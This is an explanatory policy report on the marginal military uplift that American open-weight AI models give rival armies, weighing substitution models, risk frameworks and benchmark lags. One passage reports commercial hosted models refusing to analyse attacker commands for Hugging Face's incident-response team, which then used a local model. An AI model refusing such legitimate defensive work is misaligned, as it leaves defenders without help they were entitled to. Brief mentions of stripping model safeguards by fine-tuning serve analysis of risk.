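# How much American open-weight AI models add to rival militaries

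## What is in dispute and how uplift is defined

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run and alter the model without going through its developer. American and Chinese companies both publish such models, and the armed forces of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can download them. Officials, companies and researchers in the United States disagree about how much those forces gain from American releases and whether Washington should restrict publication as a result.

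On October 16, 2026, the New York company Reflection AI published the weights of Beam, its first open-weight model, and recipes for the later stages of training (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). Suppose that an institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's ruling party, downloaded the files that evening. What could the institute do on October 17 that it could not do on October 15?

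Beam adds to the institute's capabilities only where it does something better than GLM-5.2 and every other tool within reach, or does something none of them can. GLM-5.2 is the Chinese open-weight model that Reflection meant Beam to compete with, according to *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026). Its developer, Zhipu, released it on June 13 (R Street Institute, *Model Panic*), so the institute could have run it all summer.

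### Weights and what people do with them

A language model uses a very large set of numerical parameters, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. In training, the developer runs the model on huge numbers of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The final weights are stored in files. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications office, notes that a model's performance also depends on its architecture, training procedure and data, none of which a developer has to publish along with the weights.

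*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the training data are secret and a licence limits use. Beam and Meta's Llama models are open by this definition. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, so users send their text to a hosted service and get an answer back. The provider of such a service can filter queries, watch for misuse and revoke access, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) pointed out to the US government. For instance, OpenAI worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI told NTIA that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines.

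Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task. It takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. Meta offered Llama to allied governments in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025), explaining that they could fine-tune the model on their own sensitive security data, host it on classified systems and run it on devices in the field. None of these uses technically requires the user to be an ally. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests.

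Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that every AI laboratory does it, and that the leading American ones distil their own models. The practice is contentious when the stronger model belongs to somebody else. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built a platform to copy Anthropic's closed model Fable while evading detection. Distillation matters to the dispute over open weights because it gives rivals a way to gain American capability without published weights. Fedasiuk thinks it explains less of recent Chinese progress than many in Washington believe, and that stopping it would slow Chinese laboratories but not halt them.

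### Why publication is final

A developer can remove its model files from the site that hosts them, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded, and those people can share them. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could shut it off. NTIA sees some room for takedown requests against very large models, which tend to run in commercial data centres. Such requests would not work on a data centre that belongs to a foreign army.

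A licence does not stop a rival military from using an open-weight model. Llama's terms forbid use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that researchers at two PLA institutes had used an early Llama as the base of a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta called any PLA use unauthorized but could do little more. Licences are enforced through courts, so they can restrain a firm with American customers or assets, but no American court can make the PLA delete a file. Meta would not normally learn of a breach either, because a model running on the user's own hardware sends nothing back to its developer, and journalists found out about ChatBIT only because its makers had written a paper.

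### Uplift as a difference between two worlds

Marginal uplift is what a release adds to an actor's capability beyond what the actor would have had without it. The definition compares two worlds that are alike except that in one of them the American company kept its weights to itself. For an actor $a$, a task $k$ and a date $t$:

$$U(a,k,t) = C_{\text{release}}(a,k,t) - C_{\text{no release}}(a,k,t)$$

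Here $C$ is how well the actor can do the task. Once the weights are out, nobody can observe the second term. An analyst has to estimate it, usually by asking what the actor's best substitute would have been, meaning another model or tool that does the task well enough for that actor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beam finds 70 of 100 flaws planted in a piece of software and GLM-5.2 finds 66. An institute that replaces GLM-5.2 with Beam gains four flaws in a hundred, though a headline about the release would report Beam's full score of 70. The gain is larger if the institute runs both models and each catches flaws that the other misses.

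The same subtraction underlies the "marginal risk" framework of Kapoor and colleagues, and NTIA adopted a version of it with three comparisons: against closed models, against older technology such as search engines, and against open-weight models already in circulation. The last comparison matters most in a dispute about foreign armies. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model adds minimal risk if it only offers what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, though most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against such a baseline.

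Under this definition, uplift depends on the military using the model, the job and the month, as well as on the model itself. Beam, for example, has one uplift for the PLA and another for the Iranian army.

Uplift depends partly on which country is using the model. China has laboratories that build strong models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wrote that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese and named GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no laboratories in that class, but they can download Kimi K3 too, so an American release may not do much more for them than for China. Their baseline therefore depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish. If those companies stopped, the value of an American release to Tehran or Pyongyang would rise sharply, while its value to the PLA might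 hardly change. Uplift also depends on chips and skilled staff. An army with little hardware may get more from a small, efficient model than from a stronger one that it cannot run.

The task matters because models that look equal overall can differ on a particular job. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that substitutes should be judged one capability at a time, since a model may replace another for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion autonomously. Many military jobs are undemanding. If a dozen models can summarise foreign news reports adequately, one more adds nothing, even if it is much better. But on a job that even the best models can barely do, a small lead may determine whether the actor can do it at all.

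The comparison has already reversed once over time. In 2024, NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, another chapter of the same report, said that many American open-weight models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Two years later, Hedlin urged the United States to catch up in open weights. Uplift also has a duration. If an equally strong Chinese model follows an American release after five months, the American release has given the PLA five months of use and whatever it achieved in that time. That use may start late, since an army needs hardware and working software before it can use the model. A comparison made on the day of release can also miss later harm from fine-tuned versions that the developer never tested.

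According to Commey, a substitute for an American open-weight model could come from independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, or releases by competitors or foreign companies. These substitutes suit different uses. A closed American model, reached through a middleman, may outperform every open-weight model, and NTIA observed that the hackers whom OpenAI disrupted were using closed models when open ones were available. But the provider could read their prompts and cut off their access. A staff officer analysing secret documents needs a model that runs on his own computers, so even the strongest closed model may be no substitute for him, but a somewhat weaker Chinese open-weight model is a good one.

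### Direct and indirect uplift

So far the PLA institute has been running the American model itself, which is direct uplift. NTIA listed signal detection, target recognition, combat simulation, jamming and drone swarms among the military applications that foreign researchers could explore with open-weight models. It said such models suit these uses because they cost little and work where network connections are poor.

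Indirect uplift reaches a military through its country's laboratories. Engineers at a Chinese company study how an American model is built, borrow its training methods or start from its weights, and produce a better model of their own, which the PLA then uses. CNAS told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's architecture and training process to train models that perform similarly. Companies that save on training can spend the money on products, and a government that would have subsidised the training can spend it on something else. NTIA also saw open weights as a gap in American export controls on advanced chips. The controls are meant partly to slow the training of powerful models abroad, and a country that takes finished weights needs the chips less.

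Direct uplift disappears once a substitute does the same task equally well, but indirect uplift can outlast the model it came from because engineers keep what they have learned. This complicates the subtraction above. A Chinese model that seems to make today's American release harmless may owe part of its quality to an American release of three years ago, and an analyst who treats the Chinese model as a given will miss that contribution. Indirect uplift also goes mainly to countries with laboratories able to use it, which among the four rivals means China above all. Training recipes like those that Reflection published with Beam probably add more to indirect uplift than to direct uplift. NTIA considered both forms and called the size of the effect unknown.

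### The two positions on denial

A person could favour denying American weights to North Korea but think it pointless to deny them to China, or the reverse. However, the public debate is mostly between two general positions.

Advocates of restriction argue that delaying a rival's access to a capability, even by a year, is worthwhile because military advantage is relative. A laboratory that publishes its weights gives the rival for free what it would otherwise have to spend money, chips and engineers' time to build, steal or distil. Just Security reported that Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2024, supported a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models, in order to "keep American AI out of China's hands". *Mind the Gap* (2024) warns that adversaries may use both open-weight and closed commercial models for surveillance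 and targeting, and that no approach reliably prevents this. Restriction is also easier to reverse, because a government can later allow the release of a harmless model it has held back but cannot recall a harmful one already released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), which looks for a path between open and closed, adds that users can get round a released model's built-in safeguards and that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks.

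Opponents answer that denial doesn't work, because substitutes exist, and that it harms the United States. Asked in 2024 whether anyone could keep China away from the technology, William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters: "No, I don't see how you can." Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* grants that export controls may buy time, but predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow Chinese progress and would steer the rest of the world to Chinese models, which already made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by hundreds of companies, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release, but maintains that defenders against cyberattack need models as capable as the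 attackers' and that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas. According to Tech Policy Press, the campaign's immediate target was possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The Pentagon would also lose potential benefits. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* suggests that a variety of good open-weight models could give it more suppliers, safer deployment and ways to handle unusual tasks. Forlini's *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026) reports that Reflection already had deals with several US government agencies when it unveiled the model. Commey adds that a restriction may delay small teams of defenders longer than the army it was meant for, because a state agency has other ways to get a comparable model and these teams often have none.

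## Formal models of whom a restriction delays

Kapoor and colleagues offer a six-step procedure for estimating what a release adds. They based it on threat modelling, the computer security practice of listing who might attack a system and how. They designed it for misuse such as scams and disinformation, but it also works for a military task. Suppose a PLA signals unit wants daily summaries of public and intercepted English-language text, and an American company is about to publish a model that summarises well.

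### Six steps applied to one task

1. Identify the threat, including the actor, its resources and its method. The unit has its own servers and English-speaking analysts. It would run the model on thousands of posts and transcripts a day, and the analysts would read only the summaries.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning what the actor can already do. The analysts can read and summarise by hand, with help from machine translation and keyword search. They can also run GLM-5.2 on their own servers.
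3. Describe the existing defences. American forces can encrypt their traffic and limit what soldiers post. Both measures reduce the text that reaches the unit, and they work equally well whichever model does the summarising.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A tester could give both models the same thousand documents and count the important facts that each one drops or invents. If the American model got 30 facts wrong and GLM-5.2 got 35 wrong (invented numbers), the release would be worth five facts per thousand documents.
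5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. Cheap summaries make scattered, harmless-looking posts more revealing. American forces could run the same model over their own public posts to see what a rival would learn from them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate assumes that GLM-5.2 or a successor stays available, that the unit has enough chips, and that the test documents resemble real intercepts, which are full of slang and gaps.

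For this task the marginal risk is probably low, mainly because of what the unit can already do. Using the same procedure, Kapoor and colleagues also judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software flaws, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could use models too. But they judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which fine-tuned open models had made much easier for amateurs to produce. They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say the procedure cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover threats nobody has thought of.

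### Which world to compare with

The result depends heavily on which baseline the analyst uses in the second step. Almost any current model would give the signals unit a large gain over the tools of 2022, but only a small one over GLM-5.2. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these pre-AI and post-AI baselines and finds that developers often fail to specify which they use. With a post-AI baseline, every release can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. If each of five successive models catches three more facts in a hundred than the best model before it, no single release adds much, but the unit ends up catching fifteen more in a hundred.

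GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns of this "boiling frog" effect, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats the warning. GovAI adds that a company can rarely evaluate a competitor's model accurately, so it may wrongly conclude that its own release changes nothing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes judging open-weight releases only against earlier ones, which it calls a slippery slope.

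Whether the post-AI baseline is appropriate depends on the decision. When Reflection was deciding whether to publish Beam, GLM-5.2 was already public and would stay public whatever Reflection did, so it belonged in the comparison. A legislator writing a rule for the next five years cannot take future Chinese models as given, because the rule could affect them through indirect uplift.

### Commey's actors and release policies

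Kapoor and colleagues' procedure has no explicit clock, although a substitute that is missing today may appear next spring. Commey builds a model around that wait. A laboratory already has a model with both harmful and protective uses, and a planner compares four ways of releasing it:

- Controlled access: the laboratory keeps the weights and lets users in through a hosted or gated service.
- A defender-first window: selected defenders get the model early, and the weights become public later.
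- Safeguarded open weights: everyone gets the weights at once, with the default safeguards in place.
- Minimally restricted open weights: everyone gets the weights at once, with few safeguards.

Three kinds of actor use the AI model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can pursue a substitute if the laboratory withholds the weights. Opportunistic adversaries have few resources, and there are more of them when access is easy. Distributed defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who could use the model for protection. Rival armies belong with the sophisticated adversaries. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip out safeguards, so they gain as much from safeguarded weights as from minimally restricted ones.

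Commey treats the wait for an adequate substitute as random, with an exponential distribution, so an actor's chance of getting one in the next week is the same however long it has already waited. Each actor has a rate $\lambda$ and waits $1/\lambda$ years on average. If an actor has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. Suppose a rival could get a substitute from a foreign release at a rate of 1 a year, by distillation at 0.5 and by theft at 0.5. Its total rate would be 2 a year and its average wait six months, half the wait for the foreign release alone.

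An actor can also raise its rate by spending more effort. In Commey's model, actors spend more effort when they value the capability more or when effort costs less, so withholding a very valuable AI model may prompt a rival to look harder for a replacement.

### How much a release adds

If the laboratory withholds the model, a rival has a substitute by time $t$ with probability $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. If the laboratory publishes, the rival has the capability for certain. Let $q$ be what the capability is worth to the rival. The expected gain from publication at time $t$ is

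$$q\left[1-(1-e^{-\lambda t})\right]=q\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

This gives the uplift on one date. To measure it over the whole future, Commey discounts later access at a rate $\rho$ per year. With $\rho=0.35$, a day of access one year from now counts about 70 percent as much as a day of access now. The rival still lacks a substitute at time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the discounted time without a substitute that publication removes is

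$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}e^{-\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{1}{\lambda+\rho}.$$

Commey's own formula gives the same result. Permanent access is worth $1/\rho$ and an actor's discounted access under restriction is $\lambda/[\rho(\lambda+\rho)]$, so the difference is $1/(\lambda+\rho)$.

The table applies both formulas to four rivals, with $q=1$, $t$ = one year and $\rho=0.35$. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured $\lambda$ for any army.

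| Rival's position without the release | $\lambda$ | Capability added at one year | Discounted years without a substitute removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will never get a substitute | 0 | 1.000 | 2.86 |
| Expects one in two years | 0.5 | 0.607 | 1.18 |
| Expects one in six months | 2 | 0.135 | 0.43 |
| Already holds one | – | 0 | 0 |

One year after publication, the rival with the two-year wait gains 4.5 times as much as the rival with the six-month wait. Over the whole future it gains only 2.8 times as much, because the total includes the early months, when the faster rival probably lacks a substitute too. One month after publication, the slower rival gains 0.96 and the faster one 0.85. A general who expects a crisis within weeks would therefore care about a release even if it looked nearly worthless a year out.

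The results also depend on the shape of the distribution. If the wait is exponential with an average of six months, the rival still has no substitute after a year in 13.5 percent of cases. If a Chinese laboratory instead matched each American release after exactly six months, the gain at one year would be zero, but the discounted time removed would be slightly larger, at 0.46 years. Measured lags between releases do not supply $\lambda$. The UK AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, but Commey points out that this lag is different from an actor's own wait for a working replacement.

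Commey also allows for a delay between downloading weights and using them effectively. If an army needs six months to start using the American model effectively, the release adds nothing in that time, and some rivals find a substitute before it ends. In the worked example, this delay cuts the discounted gain from 0.43 to 0.13 years for the rival with a six-month wait for a substitute, and from 1.18 to 0.77 years for the rival with a two-year wait.

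### When release is better than control

Withholding a model delays defenders too. Commey proves that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more discounted access than defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster ($\lambda_S>\lambda_D$). In that case, if the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it adds more to the defenders at every future date. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes the related argument, without equations, that restricting access alone may reduce visibility without reducing the risk in proportion.

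In two of Commey's own examples, however, publication adds more to the adversary than to the defender. In the first, $\lambda_S=0.2$ and $\lambda_D=1.5$, and after a year publication adds 0.819 to the adversary and 0.223 to the defender. In the second, the adversary is faster, with $\lambda_S=2$ and $\lambda_D=0.5$, but the capability is worth five times as much to it, so it gains 0.677 and the defender gains 0.607.

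To rank the policies, Commey adds benefits to ordinary users, misuse by opportunists and a one-time cost for the fact that nobody can recall published weights. In a simplified version, where harm is proportional to capability, there can be a threshold rate of adversary substitution. Below it controlled access is better, and above it open release is better. Let $\theta$ be the net loss from publishing if the adversary would otherwise never get the capability, divided by the discounted harm the adversary would do by having it from the first day. The threshold is

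$$\lambda_S^*=\rho\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

Suppose that publication brings other net gains worth half of that harm. Then $\theta=0.5$, and with $\rho=0.35$ the threshold is 0.35, which corresponds to an average wait of 2.9 years. Release is better if the rival would, on average, find a substitute sooner than that. If the other gains are worth only a fifth of the harm, $\theta=0.8$ and release is better only if the rival's average wait is under about nine months. Release is never better if there are no other net gains, however quickly the rival finds a substitute, and it is always better if those gains exceed the harm.

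A separate calculation covers a state that already holds an adequate substitute. Its capability is the same under both policies and cancels out, so the welfare advantage of safeguarded open weights over controlled access is

$$\frac{\Delta b+\Delta h_D-\Delta m}{\rho}-\Delta I.$$

Here $\Delta b$ is the yearly change in general benefits, $\Delta h_D$ the yearly harm that domestic defenders prevent with the model, $\Delta m$ the yearly increase in opportunistic misuse, and $\Delta I$ the added one-time cost of release. Control can still be the better policy, for instance if publication would equip many criminals, but its supporters could not justify it by what it denies the PLA.

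### What the 2,048 points show

For the full comparison, Commey lets harm rise more steeply as adversaries pull ahead of defenders and computes which of the four policies is best under each of 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. The inputs include substitution rates, opportunistic misuse, the speed of defensive deployment and the benefits of release. Safeguarded open weights are best in 43.6 percent of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent.

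Commey chose a range for each of thirteen inputs and spread the points evenly through the resulting box, so each policy's share is the fraction of the box in which it wins. That share would be a probability only if the real world were equally likely to lie anywhere in the box, and no data support that assumption or the choice of ranges. The shares also depend on the ranges. Controlled access wins 7.7 percent of the points in a narrower box and 32.3 percent in a wider one, where it almost ties with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent. Minimally restricted weights rise from 0.5 percent in the narrower box to 10.6 percent in the wider one. Of the 642 points that favour a defender-first window, 118 do so by less than 0.01 welfare units, while the median margin across all points is 0.227.

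How the shares vary within the box is more informative for a dispute about armies. The share for controlled access falls from 25.3 to 12.9 percent between the slowest and fastest quarters of the adversary-substitution range, and rises from 2.5 to 38.2 percent between the lowest and highest quarters of the opportunistic-misuse range. Over these ranges, the number of petty attackers a release enables affects the case for control more than how fast a rival state finds a substitute, so a good argument for restricting a model may have little to do with the PLA.

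### Where the military case differs

In Commey's model, an actor either has an adequate substitute or has none. In the earlier invented example, Beam finds 70 of 100 planted software flaws and GLM-5.2 finds 66. If an analyst sets the threshold for adequacy at 60, an institute with GLM-5.2 gains nothing from Beam, but at 68 it has no substitute and may gain the full $q$. Commey ties adequacy to a specified capability and acknowledges that partial substitutes would need a more complicated model, but sets no standard for any military task. Adequacy also depends on hardware. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run it, and the PLA can meet that recommendation more easily than an isolated North Korean unit can.

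A small change to the formula allows for an imperfect substitute. Let $s$ be the share of the American model's value that the substitute provides. The release then adds

$$q\left[1-s(1-e^{-\lambda t})\right].$$

An institute that already has the substitute gains $q(1-s)$. With GLM-5.2 at 66 flaws and Beam at 70, $s$ is about 0.94, so the institute gains about 6 percent of $q$. In Commey's version, it gains either nothing or all of $q$.

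The defenders in the model are mainly people who protect computer systems. Commey's clearest example is an intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's response team wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial hosted models refused to process the attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines. The episode supports the claim that defenders need models they can run themselves. It also shows that American defenders can use Chinese models in place of American ones, which weakens the argument that withholding an American model leaves them with nothing. That argument is strongest for defenders whose employers or governments forbid Chinese models.

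For many military tasks there is no comparable group of excluded defenders. A hospital's security staff can use an open-weight model to patch a server, but not to stop a drone swarm. The US armed forces can buy closed models, so withholding weights delays them less than it delays a volunteer software maintainer. Smaller partner armies that need to run models on their own hardware may be closer to Commey's defenders. Without such a group, $\Delta h_D$ is close to zero for target recognition or jamming, and the case for release has to depend on other benefits.

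Even in cybersecurity, equal access may favour the attacker. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race over each software flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. With the success rates assigned to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker takes about seven weeks on average to have an exploit ready, and the defender takes about ten to ship a patch. A better model speeds up both sides, but users do not install patches any faster. When both sides switch from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders end up hardly better off. When only defenders have Mythos Preview, attack frequency falls to 0.26.

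These results depend on success rates that a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated from benchmarks. More importantly, the attacker in this game cannot get the new capability before the laboratory publishes it. In Commey's model the adversary can, by finding a substitute, and a head start helps defenders little if the adversary finds one quickly. If defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and the adversary takes three months to find a substitute, a one-year window gives the defenders a real head start only 11 percent of the time.

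Commey's model leaves out several effects that matter between states. It does not count the money, chips and engineers that a rival spends on finding a substitute as a benefit of restriction, though advocates of restriction do. It also treats each actor's wait as independent, although one Chinese release can end the wait for all four rival militaries on the same day. Finally, it omits indirect uplift, because it begins after the laboratory has finished training and does not track what foreign engineers learn from the weights.

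*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) comes closer to modelling indirect uplift. In its model of an AI race, a developer that publishes gains some progress from outside contributors, and each competitor gains some from studying the release. A developer's payoff is its own position minus that of its best competitor. Suppose an American laboratory is at 10 and a Chinese one at 8, and publication moves them to 11 and 10. The American lead has halved. Publishing raises a developer's payoff if it gains more from outsiders than any competitor gains from the release. A laggard often meets this condition, because the leaders can learn little from its work. The model also implies that Chinese companies may have less reason to publish if they take the lead, and the supply of substitutes would then shrink.

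### Small edges in a direct contest

An adequate substitute may still be slightly worse, and in a contest between close opponents a slight difference can count. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares formulas that turn two sides' resources into chances of winning. In one of them the chance depends on the difference between the resources, $C_1$ and $C_2$:

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{k(C_2-C_1)}}.$$

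The number $k$ sets how decisive a given difference in resources is. If $k=0.04$, one of the values Hirshleifer plots, and the opponent has resources of 100, a side that goes from 95 to 105 raises its chance of winning from 45 to 55 percent. Going from 195 to 205 raises it by less than one percentage point. Hirshleifer thinks this curve fits military experience, in which a side makes an "enormous gain" when its forces go from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger.

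Suppose that a rival army's strength is 95 with a Chinese model and 100 with an American one, against an opponent at 100. Commey's formula gives an uplift of zero if the Chinese model is adequate. Hirshleifer's gives five percentage points at $k=0.04$, and 23 points at $k=0.2$, which represents a more decisive contest. An advocate of restriction can therefore accept that good substitutes exist and still object to the release.

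However, the objection depends on a direct connection between model quality and military strength. $C$ is the whole military effort, including soldiers, missiles and fuel. If better summaries raise it only from 99.9 to 100, the chance of winning rises by a tenth of a percentage point at $k=0.04$. The connection is tighter where the outcome depends mostly on software, as when one side tries to exploit a flaw before the other can patch it.

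The opponents also have to be closely matched. American forces can use closed models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the leading ones are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models. If that lead put the rival at 50 against America's 100, the same five-unit improvement would add about two percentage points to the rival's chance of winning instead of five.

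## Measured gaps between American open, Chinese open and closed models

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was Chinese, and the best American one was about three months behind it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to score models from different years. On December 3, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, and Amazon Ergo, whose weights Amazon had published two days earlier, scored 323. None of the other American companies that publish weights, such as Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Reflection AI, had a higher-scoring open model.

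A PLA institute that was already running Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore had little reason to switch to Ergo, unless Ergo was better at the institute's particular job. An army with few chips might have more reason to choose Ergo, because models with fewer parameters need less memory. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, while Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion according to the investor Tunguz. Some armies may therefore be able to run Ergo but not Kimi, and for them the relevant alternative is the best Chinese model of about Ergo's size. An army that has only consumer graphics cards is further behind, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the models that fit on such cards up to a year behind the frontier.

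When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it was 71 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's count. Ergo, now the leading American open model, was 175 days behind when it was released.

China also has several suppliers. WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 led the open models on another Artificial Analysis index with 51 points, while MiniMax's M3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro had 44 each. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, and in August Zhipu followed with GLM-5.3. In Commey's terms these are separate routes to a substitute, and their rates add, so if one company stopped publishing, a foreign army would not have to wait much longer for a substitute.

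### How a score becomes a number of months

To express a gap in time, an analyst takes the day on which an open model's weights became public and looks for the first day on which any publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Let $D$ be the release date of the open model, $S$ its score and $P(t)$ the best score of any closed model released by date $t$. The lag is

$$L = D-\min\{t : P(t)\ge S\}.$$

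Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Claude Fable 5.1 had become the first closed model to reach 337 on September 1, so the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days because nobody had published better open weights. Ergo matched a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached on June 9.

The closed record rises in jumps, so a small difference in an open model's score can change its lag by months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the record reaches 330 in June and stays there until it jumps to 350 in September. Two open models come out on December 1. The one that scores 329 is six months behind and the one that scores 331 is three months behind, although hardly anyone could tell them apart in use.

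The lag is also a backward-looking measure. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the same formula to calculate that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, since GPT-5.4 had reached 51 points that much earlier. But the best closed model already had 60 points when GLM-5.2 came out, and the formula does not predict when an open model will reach that score. Predictions from the trend have done badly. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a straight line to past lags on a single benchmark and found that it reached zero around December 3, 2026. The company did not take this very seriously and went on to check 17 other benchmarks. Raschka measured a gap of three months on December 3.

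Finally, the formula counts only public releases. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an essay in a newsletter on open models, says it is very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better internal models than their Chinese rivals, and notes that American companies often take months to release a finished model. If so, the real technical lead is longer than the lag between releases. Release dates are still mostly the right ones for estimating uplift, because a foreign army cannot run an unreleased model unless it steals the weights.

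Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found a fairly stable gap between open and closed models on a broader index. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson 2025) put the gap at seven points in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson 2026) put it at eight points for the period since January 2026, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026) scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, eight points above the 166 that an earlier issue (Mantell and Stewart 2026) had listed for Fable 5.1 a few weeks before. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index as it does on the Progress Index, the gap in points has not changed since the spring.

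### Why different tests give different lags

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US standards institute NIST, assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June (CAISI 2026). Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months before it in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it in February 2026.

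A general index averages many tests, so strong coding results can offset weak results elsewhere. Open models are weaker at interpreting images. When Epoch AI tested models on 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, open models trailed closed ones by about seven months, nearly twice the lag on its general index. Furniture photographs differ from satellite images, but seven months is probably the better starting estimate for the lag in target recognition.

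The measured gap also depends on whether the benchmark questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, either deliberately or without noticing. Interconnects adds that Chinese laboratories keep improving their benchmark scores in the months when American ones test finished models before release.

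Closed models do not always do better on private tests, though. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes ten break-in scenarios that security researchers made from flaws they had found themselves, including a way to take over accounts at a major American bank. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 did better on them than Claude Opus 4.6, the model Zhipu had allegedly distilled it from.

Military work resembles a private test, because no developer has tuned a model on a PLA unit's intercepts. If Chinese companies tune their models to public benchmarks more than Amazon does, Ergo may trail Kimi on such work by less than the 14 points between their scores, or even lead it. The published scores are not enough to determine whether this is the case.

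### Cyber tasks

Cyber operations are the military activity that existing tests come closest to measuring. The most detailed public study of the lag is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute. AISI used two kinds of test:

- Narrow tasks check single skills, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or attacking a website. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from easy for a technically minded beginner to hard for someone with ten years in the field.
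- Cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need some 20 hours for it.

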